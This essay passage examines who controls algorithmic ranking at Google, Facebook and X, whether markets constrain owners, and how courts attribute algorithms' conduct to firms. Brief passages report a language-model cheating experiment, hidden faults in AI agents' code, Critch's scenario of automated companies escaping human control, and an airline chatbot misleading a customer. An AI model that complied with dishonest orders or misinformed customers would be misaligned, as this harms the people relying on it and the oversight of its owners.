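For many years Google Search ranked pages mainly with *signals* engineers had designed, such as where the words of a query appeared on a page and how many other pages linked to it. In 2015 Google disclosed a learned component called RankBrain, which helped with queries the search engine had not received before. Bloomberg reported at the time that Google had asked its search engineers to look at some pages and guess which one the search engine would rank first. The engineers were right 70% of the time and RankBrain 80%. So even people who had built the older system could not reliably predict individual results, although they could trace the causes of a bad one.

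In the US government's antitrust case over Google's search business, Pandu Nayak, a vice-president in charge of search quality, testified in 2023 that Google had since added other learned systems, including DeepRank, which uses a language model to match queries with pages. But he thought it risky to turn all of ranking over to such systems, because they would be very hard to control. Another important component, Navboost, was much simpler. It mostly recorded which results people had clicked for a given query over the previous 13 months. Judge Amit Mehta concluded in his 2024 opinion that newer AI had not removed the need for such user data.

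The later remedies stage of the case produced notes of a government interview with HJ Kim, a Google engineer. Kim said that engineers still crafted most signals by hand so that they would know what to fix if something broke. He thought that Microsoft's search engine relied more on machine learning and was therefore harder to repair.

Google had an interest in how the court saw its technology, so its employees' testimony is not neutral. But the preference they described was expensive, and it is hard to see why a company would invent it. That preference also means that the opacity of learned models is partly their owners' choice. Google had the data, money and researchers to learn much more of its ranking from data, but for years it held back so that its engineers could still find faults. It has since put AI-written answers above many of its results, and engineers have no short list of signals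 to check for those answers.

### Facebook's lost tool

Facebook moved to learned ranking earlier. In 2010 its engineers described a formula, known as EdgeRank, that anyone could follow:

score = sum over interactions of (closeness to the person × weight of the interaction × freshness)

In 2013 Lars Backstrom, who then managed News Feed ranking, estimated that the model behind the feed contained about 100,000 weights, more than any engineer can keep in mind. The point values that Facebook gave to comments and reactions in 2018 were a short, readable list, but they were applied to predictions from models like this one.

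People could still argue about the readable part in ordinary terms. Leaked documents described by KEYT, a Californian broadcaster, show that Facebook used surveys as well as experiments to decide how much each interaction should count. Many users, for example, placed little value on having their posts reshared. The leaked files that Cameron and colleagues published include an internal discussion of whether comments consisting of a sticker should count for less, a question on which employees could have an opinion without knowing any machine learning.

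However, in a file from the same collection titled "'Understand This Post's Ranking' — How I Miss Thee!", an employee laments the loss of an internal tool that had helped staff understand why a single post ranked where it did. Cameron and colleagues' short description does not explain why the tool disappeared or whether anything replaced it, and other engineers may not have shared the employee's view. But Facebook had once thought such explanations worth building. Losing them was presumably a result of decisions about maintenance or priorities, since using learned models doesn't force a company to delete its debugging tools. The models may also have changed so much that the tool's explanations were no longer accurate, in which case both the company's decisions and the changes in the models would have contributed.

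Users got their own tool in March 2019, when Sethuraman (2019), in *Why Am I Seeing This?*, announced that they could tap on a post in the News Feed to learn why it was there. Sethuraman called this the first time Facebook had built information about ranking into the app. In *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023), Meta announced that it was extending the feature to short videos and promised to show how a user's earlier activity "may have informed" the models. That careful wording is probably honest. Telling a user that she sees a cookery video because she has watched others explains why the model considered it, but not why it came first.

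### X's code from 2023 to 2026

X shows the change most clearly, because it has published its ranking code several times. The version of March 2023, when the company was still called Twitter, used hundreds of hand-engineered features, according to *X just open sourced its algorithm*, a guide to the later code. A *feature* is an input that an engineer has chosen and defined, such as how often a user has liked an author's posts in the past month. Learned models turned the features into predictions, which the system combined using published weights. A table by PostEverywhere, which sells social media software, lists the weights as 0.5 for a predicted like, 1 for a predicted repost and −369 for a predicted report.

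This made the objective unusually clear but did little to clarify the other levels. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, explained why in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* (2023). Twitter had not released the trained models or the data behind them, and releasing them would have violated users' privacy. So nobody outside the company could work out why a particular tweet had or hadn't reached a particular user. The weights weren't in the code either, because Twitter adjusted them often and stored them separately. It had already changed them once in the short time between the release and Narayanan's essay.

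PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports that on 10 January 2026 Elon Musk promised to publish the code of X's new algorithm within a week and update it every month. He admitted that the algorithm was "dumb" and needed massive improvements, but said the public could at least watch the company struggle with it. Researchers told Engadget that the release was not the kind of transparency that would help anyone understand the platform (*X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, 2026).

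The notes for the May version contain the boldest statement of the change: "We have eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics from the system" (X, 2026). The features were replaced by a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, adapted from xAI's Grok. The model receives a record of what the user has liked, replied to, shared and so on. For each candidate post, it estimates the probability of 15 actions, including a reply, a click, a pause to look, a new follow, a block and a report. The score is still the sum of weight × probability over all the actions, with positive weights for actions such as liking and negative weights for blocking, muting and reporting.

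X withheld the values of the weights until August 2026, when it published a code base 10 to 15 times larger. Keith Coleman, its vice-president of product, told TechCrunch that outsiders could run some of the systems themselves, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. But they can run much less than the live system. In May X had supplied a miniature two-layer version of the ranking model. The anonymous notes *What's missing* (2026) list what the August release left out, including the live model's trained parameters, the instructions given to the Grok-based system that classifies posts, the advertising auction and several cut-off points that X had replaced with a dummy value of 9.99.

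### What people at X still set by hand

The claim about hand-engineered features is narrower than it sounds. It covers what goes into the model. People still decide a great deal about what happens to the predictions afterwards:

| Part of the system | What determines it | Public since August 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that a user will reply | A learned model | Only its design and a miniature version |
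| Weight of a reply | People at X | Yes |
| Removal of muted words, blocked accounts and old posts | Rules written by people | Mostly |
| Limit on repeated posts by one author | A formula chosen by people | Yes |
| Labels for spam and similar posts | Grok, following instructions | Not the instructions |

The guide *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, whose author went through the August code with the help of AI, counts about sixty predictions and describes five adjustments after the sum. One of them keeps a prolific author from filling the feed. The author's first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75% and the fourth about 34%, down to a minimum of 25%. These figures fit a simple formula:

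share kept by the nth post = 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ⁿ⁻¹

Engineers wrote other adjustments by hand instead of having a model learn them from clicks. One can lift a post by a little-known author to about fifteenth place so that somebody sees it. Another gives original posts from people who follow each other a reply weight of 20 instead of 5. A third is a filter for Brazil's 2026 elections, with the relevant law quoted in a comment above it.

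The settings have also kept changing. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, tracked the weight of the prediction that a user will mark a post "not interested". The weight was −43.2 in August 2026, −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and −55.72 in December. The first two changes are increases in size of exactly 10%, and the last is one of almost exactly 5%. Training a model rarely produces such round steps, so somebody probably made these changes by hand. Mick is a user who reads each release with an AI model's help, not a spokesman for X, but the round percentages support his account.

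So an engineer at X can understand the objective and, with patience, the code, but outsiders can easily misread both. After the August release, people worked out that a report weighed −234 and a like 0.5, and concluded that one report cancelled 468 likes. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains the mistake. The report weight multiplies the estimated chance that the current viewer will report the post, not the number of reports other people have made. It has to be large to matter because reports are so rare.

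### One reversal with a reason and one without

Two invented posts show where engineers' understanding stops. Ana follows a friend who has posted a photograph of his garden and a neighbour who has posted a complaint about parking. The weights are 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and −43.2 for "not interested".

| | Garden photo | Parking complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 20% | 10% |
| Chance of a reply | 1% | 4% |
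| Chance of "not interested" | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Score with these weights | 0.100 + 0.050 − 0.043 = **0.107** | 0.050 + 0.200 − 0.130 = **0.120** |
| Score if "not interested" weighs −55.72 | 0.100 + 0.050 − 0.056 = **0.094** | 0.050 + 0.200 − 0.167 = **0.083** |
| Score with the old weights after retraining | **0.107** | 0.050 + 0.175 − 0.130 = **0.095** |

At first the parking complaint ranks higher. If X raises the penalty as it did between August and December, the garden post moves ahead. Anyone can explain that the order changed because the company decided to care more about posts people don't want, and Ana is three times as likely to reject the complaint as the garden post.

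In the last row, X has left the weights unchanged but retrained the model on more recent behaviour, and the model's estimate of Ana's chance of replying to the complaint has fallen from 4% to 3.5%. The order still reverses. An engineer can point to the changed estimate and check whether the new model predicts replies better on average. But if Ana's neighbour asks what about his post, or about Ana, lowered the estimate by half a percentage point, the answer is that a very large number of parameters each changed a little.

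An engineer can find some of the reasons for an estimate by testing what it depends on. For example, the engineer could delete Ana's last argument about parking from her history, run the model again and see whether the estimate falls further. X's model scores each post without looking at the other candidates, so the rest of the queue doesn't affect a repeated test. But the tests don't produce a rule the engineer could have written down beforehand, and nobody is going to run them for every post that drops a place.

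### Whether owners need to understand single posts

Supporters of the owner-power reading can accept all of this and ask why it matters. The chief executive of a supermarket chain does not know why a particular cashier packed a bag badly, but she can still run the company well by setting targets, watching the figures and replacing managers. Platform owners never understood each of their users either, or each of the thousands of human moderators some of them employed.

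The comparison is mostly right. An owner can have effective control without being able to explain why the garden post ranked above the parking complaint. When somebody at X raised the penalty for unwanted posts by 10%, they could expect fewer of them without knowing which ones would disappear.

But a chief executive has some help that the owner of a model lacks. She can ask the cashier and will probably get an answer that is at least partly true. Staff also tell her about problems she did not think to measure. Their mistakes are mostly independent, so if one cashier starts packing eggs badly, the others carry on as before. Retraining a model, by contrast, changes its behavior in everybody's feed at once.

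Understanding decisions about individual items also matters when something breaks. Facebook's engineers knew in October 2021 that misleading posts were rising in the feed when they should have been falling, but they took about five months to find the cause. Such cases help explain why Google preferred signals it could repair. Someone whose post vanished or whose account was closed usually cares only about that one decision. Since August, X has let people who post regularly download a record of the labels on their account and posts. The record covers filters, but it doesn't show why Ana's neighbour's post ranked below the one about a garden.

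### Levers that only an experiment can explain

A more serious difficulty for the chief executive's position is that owners often don't know what their own controls do. In 2023 Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' tweets by between two and four. The resulting increase in reach could be smaller than twofold or larger than fourfold, depending on the user and the tweet, because a higher score affects who sees a tweet, which affects who responds to it, which affects later scores. Narayanan therefore called it completely incorrect to conclude that these subscribers reached two to four times as many people. Only the company could know the real increase, and only if it had compared users with and without the boost.

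Companies run such comparisons, known as A/B tests, all the time, and learn much of what they know about their systems' effects from them. In a May 2018 presentation titled "Is Ranking Good?", included in Cameron and colleagues' collection, an employee answered "Probably," because people used Facebook less as soon as the company switched ranking off. The employee also described a less welcome effect. If the feed hides dull acquaintances, accepting their friend requests has no downside, so a "friend" comes to mean someone who might one day post something interesting. Colleagues disagreed in the comments. Nobody could have found this effect by reading the code, because no setting in the ranking formula referred to the meaning of friendship.

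Engineers can still be in control of a system when they have to experiment to learn what a change does, just as a brewer who changes the yeast and tastes the result is in control of the beer. But their tests last a few weeks and usually count things like visits and replies, so they can miss a slow change in people's politics. Gauthier and colleagues found one such change on X after seven weeks, but only because they asked people about politics.

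An A/B test can also miss effects on the people who write the posts. Suppose half of all users get a feed that rewards arguments. Political parties notice and write angrier posts, as a Polish party told Facebook it had done. The other half of users see those posts too, so comparing the two halves understates the effect of the change. The company may conclude that the change was harmless when it has made the whole platform worse.

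Outsiders sometimes find effects that the company did not look for or did not publish. A 2026 study of X in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, described in 404 Media's *X's algorithm feeds off ragebait and impacts Democrats more, study finds* (2026), found that the feed put engagement above everything else and served more provocative posts to people who said they were Democrats. The exact reason for the difference is unclear. X's objective and most of its code were public by then, but nobody would have expected the difference from reading them.

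In October 2026, Musk announced another change, with new models that better predict how long people will look at a post and whether they will read it to the end. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026), X had not explained how much weight these predictions would get relative to the existing ones. People may spend longer on a post because it is better written or simply because it is longer, and X will have to try the change to learn its effect.

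In the dispute about power, not knowing why a model ranked a single post matters much less than not knowing the model's effects. An owner who tests widely and looks at the results can steer a model that nobody can explain. If he tests only for engagement, he can steer engagement but not the feed's other effects.

### When the weights are learned too

X's design still uses human judgment to turn predictions into a feed, but a *generative recommender* may not. It produces the next items directly, much as a chatbot produces the next word, instead of scoring a list of candidates. In 2025, the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou described one such system, OneRec, which already handled about a quarter of the requests to its main apps. Kuaishou expressed its preferences through a reward used in training, and another learned network helped combine predictions, such as likes and viewing time, into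 that reward.

In a system like this, even the reversal in Ana's feed that anyone could explain becomes harder to explain, like the other one. There may be no "not interested" weight to raise by 10%, in which case the company has to change the reward, retrain the model and check the results. It can still add filters at the end or return to the old system, so it hasn't lost the ability to stop. But its most precise control has become slower and less predictable, and even the objective, which used to be the easiest level to understand, is partly a model's summary of past behaviour.

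Language models are also replacing explicit rules. X now has Grok label posts that fish for replies. According to the company's description, quoted by Mick, "predicted replies are not counted" for a post with that label. The penalty is clear, but Grok now classifies a post that ends with a question as fishing for replies or just asking something, and its instructions are unpublished. Mick could not confirm that the penalty was in force, because X had not published the last switch.

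Engineers may also find it harder to understand the code itself, which they are supposed to always be able to do by reading it. In October 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. That share has probably grown a good deal since. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, reviewers left most of the hidden faults in an AI agent's programs unrepaired, even though the programs were short.

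AI also helps people read code. The December release that Mick examined changed 211 files and added about 15,000 lines, but he read it with Claude and had a summary ready for his followers almost at once. Engineers inside a company can do the same, and they can also run the real system to check what the AI tells them. Without that check, they understand their own code roughly as well as Mick's followers understand the release from his summary.

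## Whether owners are themselves steered by metrics and competitors

An owner might have little choice about what a ranking system does, even if the owner's engineers understood every line of it. According to the no-one-in-charge reading, owners can give any order, but they will lose their position if they go outside a narrow range. A successor or rival then soon restores the old practices.

Suppose the head of a social network orders a feed with fewer quarrels. If the owner-power reading is right, users get a calmer feed, the company earns somewhat less, and the owner stays in charge. If the loss-of-control reading is right, the quarrels continue, or nobody can tell whether they have stopped. If the no-one-in-charge reading is right, the feed becomes calmer as intended, but users then drift to a noisier competitor, the share price falls, and two years later a new chief executive reverses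 the change.

### Rule by nobody

The idea predates the software. In *Reflections on Violence*, published in The New York Review of Books, the political theorist Hannah Arendt (1969) described bureaucracy as "the rule by Nobody", an intricate system of offices in which no one bears responsibility. She called it "a tyranny without a tyrant" and argued that if tyranny is government that does not have to account for itself, bureaucracy is the worst kind, because there is nobody left to ask for an account.

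Drivers who wrote "escalate to manager" in their e-mails to Uber would recognise the feeling that no one is in charge. But Arendt had in mind a system where everyone is equally powerless, and Uber may still have someone in charge even if drivers can't find them.

In Salon's *Why the world stopped making sense* (2025), Dan Davies, a former banking regulator, defines an *accountability sink* as a mechanism that produces decisions with no identifiable human owner. In one example from his book *The Unaccountability Machine*, retold by Today in the Markets, an airline overbooks a flight and removes the passengers with the fewest frequent-flyer miles. The employee who carries out the policy did not set it and cannot change it, and even the chief executive can say the decision was company policy.

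Davies meant to denounce such arrangements, but after about a year of writing he realised that no industrial society could do without them. People want a judge to follow the law, for example, not personal whims. He also proposed a "fundamental law of accountability", quoted in Working Library's *Unaccountability machine*, which states that people can be held accountable for a decision exactly to the extent that they can change it. Under this law, the airline employee can't be held accountable, but the chief executive, who could order a new policy, can. So an accountability sink makes the responsible person hard to find. Showing that no one is responsible would require a reason why the chief executive couldn't change the policy either.

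In *Dude, you broke the Future!*, from December 2017, the science fiction writer Charles Stross called corporations "very old, very slow" artificial intelligences. He argued that whatever a company makes, it also has a hidden goal of generating revenue, because without money it goes bust or a bigger company takes it over. By his figures, a typical company in the S&P 500 index of large American firms lasted 60 years in the 1950s and less than 20 by 2017. Companies can replace everyone who works for them, including the chief executive, though Stross conceded that chief executives can make a company serve their own wishes to some extent.

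Ted Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, argued that corporations lack insight, the ability to ask whether what they are doing is a good idea. The people who run them presumably have insight, but capitalism does not reward them for using it. Yet Chiang also said that Facebook didn't sell a version without advertisements because it didn't want to, which sounds more like a choice than a constraint. Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) accepted that corporations and future AI systems are both "non-human optimizers", but warned against taking the likeness too far. One difference is that shareholders can vote to change what a company does.

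The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi traced the pattern back to the industrial revolution. The title of their essay, *Behold the AI shoggoth* (2023), refers to H. P. Lovecraft's shoggoths, shapeless artificial servants that rebelled against their makers. People in the technology industry had begun comparing chatbots to them. In a passage quoted by Wash Park Prophet (2023), Farrell and Shalizi replied that people have lived among shoggoths for centuries, because markets and bureaucracies are shoggoths too, which turn the scattered knowledge of millions into useful simplifications, such as a price. In a later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, they added that these systems have no intentions, and seem monstrous to people disadvantaged by the power relations they create. But if those relations disadvantage some people,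 they presumably benefit others, most obviously owners.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch made the idea more precise in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). A robust agent-agnostic process tends to continue if somebody interferes with one participant, and it does not depend on who performs which step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front.

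Critch's main example is an imagined "production web" of companies. Software automates management, companies that don't use it fall behind, and the automated companies increasingly trade with one another until humans can no longer stop them. In a second version engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in a third the banks automate too, but the ending is the same because competitive pressure corrects any departure from the trend. Critch still thought individual decisions mattered, and recommended both changing what the participants want and reducing the pressure on them. His definition also suggests testing existing companies by seeing whether the outcome changes when different people are in charge.

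### From pressure to compulsion

Applied to platforms, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Owners steer by metrics, which stand in for goals that are hard to measure.
2. If a company holds back on those metrics, rivals take its users, workers or money.
3. Investors replace executives whose companies fall behind.
4. So anyone who wants to stay in charge gives much the same orders, and the power that workers and users lose passes to nobody.

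In a hypothetical example, two similar apps can each add a more compulsive feed. The table shows one app's monthly profit in millions of dollars, and the same figures apply to the other app.

| | Rival holds back | Rival adds the feed |
|---|---|---|
| This app holds back | 100 | 50 |
| This app adds the feed | 130 | 80 |

The app earns 30 million more a month by adding the feed, whatever its rival does. Both therefore add it and earn 80 million each, although they would have earned 100 million each if neither had. An owner who held back alone would still make 50 million. Owners therefore have a reason to add the feed, but they would be forced to only if 50 million were too little to keep the company in business or the owner in charge.

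### Who chooses the metrics

A Working Library applies Davies's ideas to Fox News, where nobody seems to have explicitly decided to lie about voting machines. Staff understood they had to keep audience numbers up, and the later decisions followed from that. But even in this account, somebody had earlier declared or strongly implied that only the audience mattered.

Debt can narrow a company's goals further. Davies told Salon that managers of an indebted company need to know only whether it can make its payments. Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter left the company with about $13 billion of debt and less room to lose revenue, though Musk chose to finance the purchase that way.

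According to a comment on the online essay *Accountability sinks*, Ivan Vendrov argues that companies chasing simple engagement metrics are being economically irrational. He says they prefer these metrics because nobody wants to be responsible for a judgment and because managers want measures that are hard to fake. If he is right, much of the pressure to chase metrics comes from inside the company, and an owner could reduce it without losing to a rival. Facebook's 2018 feed change is some evidence that owners can do this, since Mark Zuckerberg adopted a new measure of success that he expected to reduce the time people spent on Facebook.

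### The short-video race

The best evidence that rivals force companies to change their products is how other platforms responded to TikTok. TikTok, which plays an endless series of short videos, mostly by strangers, reached a billion monthly users in 2021. Facebook tried a separate app called Lasso in 2018, closed it in July 2020, and launched Reels inside Instagram in more than 50 countries that August. YouTube began testing Shorts in September, and Snapchat launched Spotlight in November.

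The companies were watching one another closely. In India, for example, Instagram introduced Reels within two weeks of the government banning TikTok at the end of June 2020.

In February 2022, Meta reported the first quarterly fall in Facebook's daily users, and Zuckerberg named TikTok as a fast-growing competitor. Meta's shares fell 26% the next day, cutting the company's value by more than $230 billion. Yet Reels, Meta's rival to TikTok, earned less from advertising than the posts it displaced, and in October 2022 Meta put the loss at more than $500 million a quarter. Many users also disliked the shift to Reels. After a protest that July under the slogan "Make Instagram Instagram again", Instagram temporarily showed fewer recommended posts.

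So Meta spent money on a format that many of its users said they did not want, because it expected to lose more by leaving the format to TikTok. That closely resembles the invented table, and quick profits alone can't explain it.

Competition did not determine everything about the format, however. Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, had stronger protections for minors than TikTok did. Meta made about $39 billion in profit in 2021, so it could probably have built Reels more carefully. Its executives might answer that profits are a poor guide to how secure a social network's position is, because every user who leaves gives friends a reason to leave too, and that MySpace had also once seemed secure.

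Delivery companies have less money to spare. In Spain, Just Eat employed its couriers, while Glovo kept using self-employed ones after a 2021 law was supposed to end the practice. Just Eat sued Glovo for €295 million in 2024, arguing that breaking labour law had given Glovo an unfair advantage. Whether or not the claim is legally sound, it suggests that employing couriers costs more. Glovo announced in December 2024 that it would employ its Spanish couriers, after large fines and with its founder under criminal investigation. Competition had made employing couriers expensive, but Just Eat had done it for years and was still in business.

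### Owners with room to refuse

Investors sometimes replace executives for putting other aims ahead of profit. Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, held a certificate for high social and environmental standards. In May 2017, after an investor publicly criticised its spending, the board replaced the chief executive, Chad Dickerson, and cut jobs. Etsy gave up the certificate within the year, and in 2018 it raised its fee on sales from 3.5% to 5%.

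Meta's investors can't do this to Zuckerberg, whose special shares carry about 60% of the votes. Many objected in 2022 to his spending on virtual reality. The division responsible lost $13.7 billion that year, $16.1 billion in 2023 and $17.7 billion in 2024. Zuckerberg responded to the pressure by cutting 11,000 jobs in November 2022, partly because a low share price matters to staff who are paid in shares. But an owner who can lose $47.5 billion in three years on a personal conviction can afford some restraint elsewhere. That makes it harder to blame competition for his refusal in 2020 to extend a safety fix to the whole feed.

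Musk also had room to refuse. In July 2023 he said that Twitter's advertising revenue had fallen by about half, and that November he publicly swore at advertisers who were leaving, yet he remained in charge. His takeover is also the closest case to Critch's test, because the owner changed while the product stayed much the same. Under Musk, the company restored banned accounts, dismissed most of its staff and boosted his own posts. But it kept ranking posts by predicted engagement and gave more space to video. The change of owner evidently had a large effect on who could speak and who was heard, but a smaller effect on the basic design of the feed.

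A monopoly gives owners another kind of freedom. In his 2024 opinion in the Google search case, Judge Amit Mehta described a 2020 internal Google study which found that the company would not lose search revenue even if it made its results significantly worse. A company in that position could also afford to make some improvements that cost it money.

Investors who discipline executives are owners too, so if they can force an executive to obey, some of the power has passed to them rather than to no one. Davies takes this view himself. He told Salon that debt-financed takeovers from the 1970s onwards were part of a "real, brutal class war", in which investors disciplined managers and won over chief executives with stock options. He also called the idea that the law requires managers to maximise value for shareholders "pure ideology".

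People who think no one is in charge can reply that fund managers lose clients if their returns lag, so investors are no freer than executives. This is plausible for a pension fund with small stakes in thousands of companies, but it does not describe Zuckerberg or Musk. The idea that no one is in charge therefore fits a struggling delivery company with scattered shareholders much better than it fits Meta, X or Google.

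### Constraint without an excuse

Critics can object that this reading excuses the powerful, since any executive can say that somebody else would have done the same. Arendt addressed that defence in *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship*, a 1964 essay about the trial of the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann. She accepted that a political scientist has to describe officials as replaceable cogs. But a court tries a person, she argued, and asks a defendant who blames the system why he became a cog or remained one. She treated the system as a circumstance that, like poverty, may lessen the blame for a crime without excusing it.

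The same reasoning applies to delivery apps, though nothing on them compares with Eichmann's crimes. Competition may explain why an executive approved a harsh system for closing accounts, and it may reduce the blame, but the executive can still resign, which is easier for a rich executive than for most people. Davies's law of accountability seems more lenient, because executives don't have to answer for outcomes they can't change. But it still leaves them responsible for everything they could have changed without losing the company, which is a great deal for Zuckerberg or Musk.

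Executives can also try to change the conditions they compete under. Stross pointed out that carmakers paid lobbyists to get laws that favoured cars. An executive who would treat workers better if rivals did the same should welcome a law that binds them all. Amazon, Uber and Instacart may have honest objections to New York's law on account closures, but their lawsuit against it makes it harder for them to blame competition for how they treat workers.

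### What software adds to markets

Markets put pressure on employers long before anyone wrote a dispatch algorithm, and software makes them react faster. In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two booksellers on Amazon were each asking more than a million dollars for a textbook about flies. Every day, one seller's software set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, apparently to undercut it slightly. The other seller's software then charged about 1.2706 times as much as the first, perhaps because that seller did not have the book and would have had to buy a copy. Each round therefore multiplied the price:

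0.9983 × 1.2706 ≈ 1.268

A price rose by nearly 27% a day, from $2.2 million to $23.7 million in ten days. Nobody had intended the increase, and it ended when somebody noticed. Two people setting prices by hand would have stopped much sooner.

In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by several per cent and mostly recovered within about half an hour. O'Reilly's *Maximizing paper clips* attributes the crash purely to faulty software, although official investigators also pointed to nervous markets and one fund's very large sale. The article adds that software may be more dangerous when it works properly and maximises short-term shareholder value. In a crash that moves too fast for them, the people in charge lose control, but when efficient software gives every company the same incentive, the situation is closer to nobody being in charge.

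The scale of algorithmic control seems to add less that is new. A head office could already impose one rule on everybody, and paper forms also handled unusual cases badly. But a platform can change the pay of every courier in a country in one afternoon, while a chain of shops once had to send instructions to hundreds of managers.

Removing staff who could refuse may be the most important change. Arendt argued that no government had ever relied on violence alone, because even a tyrant needs police and soldiers willing to obey. She thought only robot soldiers could change that. Companies also depend on co-operation. In 2018, after thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, the company decided not to renew it. Software is less likely to object, as Köbis and colleagues' cheating experiment with language models showed.

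Removing managers who could ignore orders gives an owner more power if the owner is free to choose the orders, but little if market pressure determines them. Couriers lose something in both cases, because a manager who quietly ignored a bad rule protected them from market pressure as well as from the owner.

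## How courts and regulators assign an algorithm's conduct to a firm

A court has to decide who, if anyone, must compensate the person harmed, even when an executive blames competitors for a harsh rule or an engineer can't explain a model's result. *Attribution* means treating what a system did as the act of a particular person or company. *Liability* is a legal duty to pay for harm or put it right. Courts can impose liability without attribution, as when a dog's owner has to pay for a bite even though the bite isn't considered the owner's act.

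### The responsibility gap

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that nobody can fairly answer for what some machines do. In outline:

1. People are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they know enough about it and have enough control over it.
2. If a machine keeps learning while in use, its makers and operators cannot predict what it will do, because experience changes the rules it follows.
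3. So it would be unfair to hold any of them responsible.

Society must then either give up such machines or accept that nobody will answer for some of the harm they do.

A common reply is that somebody chose to release a machine they knew was unpredictable. A person who lights a bonfire in a dry summer can be held responsible for the damage even if nobody could have predicted the fire's path. This argument works for the kinds of harm the maker could have expected, but less well when a carefully tested machine does something nobody had imagined.

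Daniel Tigard denied in 2021 that there is a responsibility gap. He argued that holding people responsible includes asking them to explain what happened and to change how they act, and that people can do both even if they did not predict the harm. John Danaher accepts that there are gaps but welcomes some of them. When every option wrongs somebody, as in rationing medical treatment, leaving the choice to a machine may spare people from blame they do not deserve. This argument needs careful limits because a delivery company would also like to avoid blame.

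Also in 2021, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci split the problem into four gaps. There may be nobody to blame, nobody who can explain the outcome to those affected, no official who has to account for it in public, and nobody who feels obliged to prevent a similar outcome. Compensation alone does not fill any of these gaps. For example, a company can compensate a courier without knowing why its model closed the courier's account.

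Few of the cases in this dispute fit Matthias's description. The message to Sebastian Galassi's account was sent by a fixed rule that somebody had set up. Twitter's amplification of right-wing politicians comes closer, since it emerged from machine learning and the company could not explain it. But Twitter could no longer claim to be unaware of the amplification after publishing the finding in 2021.

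### An airline and its chatbot

Jake Moffatt booked a flight with Air Canada in November 2022, after a grandmother's death. A chatbot on the airline's website suggested that travellers could apply for the cheaper bereavement fare afterwards. Staff later said they could not, and Moffatt claimed the difference of 880 Canadian dollars, according to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability* (2024). Business Law Today reports that the airline admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words", but argued that the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

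In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation (carelessly giving someone false information that they reasonably rely on). The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including what the chatbot told customers (Barry Sookman, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024). Moffatt received about 812 dollars, including interest and fees.

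According to the Canadian law firm Lenczner Slaght (2024), Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, and the tribunal inferred that the airline was calling the chatbot a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The case became famous because people attributed the tribunal's phrase to the airline. The airline's argument was weak even without the inference, because companies are routinely liable for what their representatives tell customers.

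The tribunal decides small claims, so other courts do not have to follow its decisions. Apparently neither side offered evidence of how the chatbot worked or who had designed it. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, but did not investigate what the airline could have done. The decision is therefore very little help in working out who can prevent a chatbot's mistake, although it does show who has to pay for one.

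### Uber, Ola and the symbolic reviewer

In its defence in Amsterdam, Uber insisted that people had made the decisions, whereas firms usually blame the algorithm.

Uber told several drivers that it was closing their accounts for fraud, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. The drivers asked how it had reached that conclusion. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can demand meaningful information about the logic of a significant decision if it was solely automated. Uber replied that its staff had reviewed the cases, and a lower court accepted this. On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that the decisions counted as solely automated because the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", in the translation quoted by Fountain Court Chambers.

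The court ruled for three of the four drivers in that case. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* concludes from the ruling that a reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. According to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, the court also held that protecting trade secrets did not justify Uber's withholding information relevant to explaining the decisions.

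The court also ruled on Ola, a rival ride-hailing company, on the same day. WageIndicator reports that Ola's drivers wanted to see, among other things, the "fraud probability score" and "earning profile" the company kept on each of them, and to know how it allocated rides. The court treated several such processes at the two companies, including ride allocation and fraud scoring, as automated decisions. So a company may have to explain such decisions even if its software never closes anyone's account.

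In October 2023 an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to explain the closures as ordered, plus €4,000 for each further day it did not comply, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023). The penalty was the same whether Uber was unwilling or unable to explain them. In 2026 the Dutch regulator imposed a much larger fine over the same practice, which Uber has appealed.

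### Two orders against Foodinho

In June 2021 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined Foodinho, Glovo's Italian company, €2.6 million. It also ordered the company to let couriers challenge automated decisions, check that the data behind its scoring were accurate, and prevent discriminatory use of customers' ratings. Inspectors returned in 2022 and 2023 and found, among other problems, the score that the company's representatives could not explain.

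The second order, in November 2024, raised the fine to €5 million. It banned Foodinho from using facial recognition on couriers and required the company to rewrite the messages it sent when blocking or deactivating an account. Foodinho's Spanish parent ran the platform, but the Garante held Foodinho responsible because it was a *controller*, the data protection term for whoever decides why and how to use personal data.

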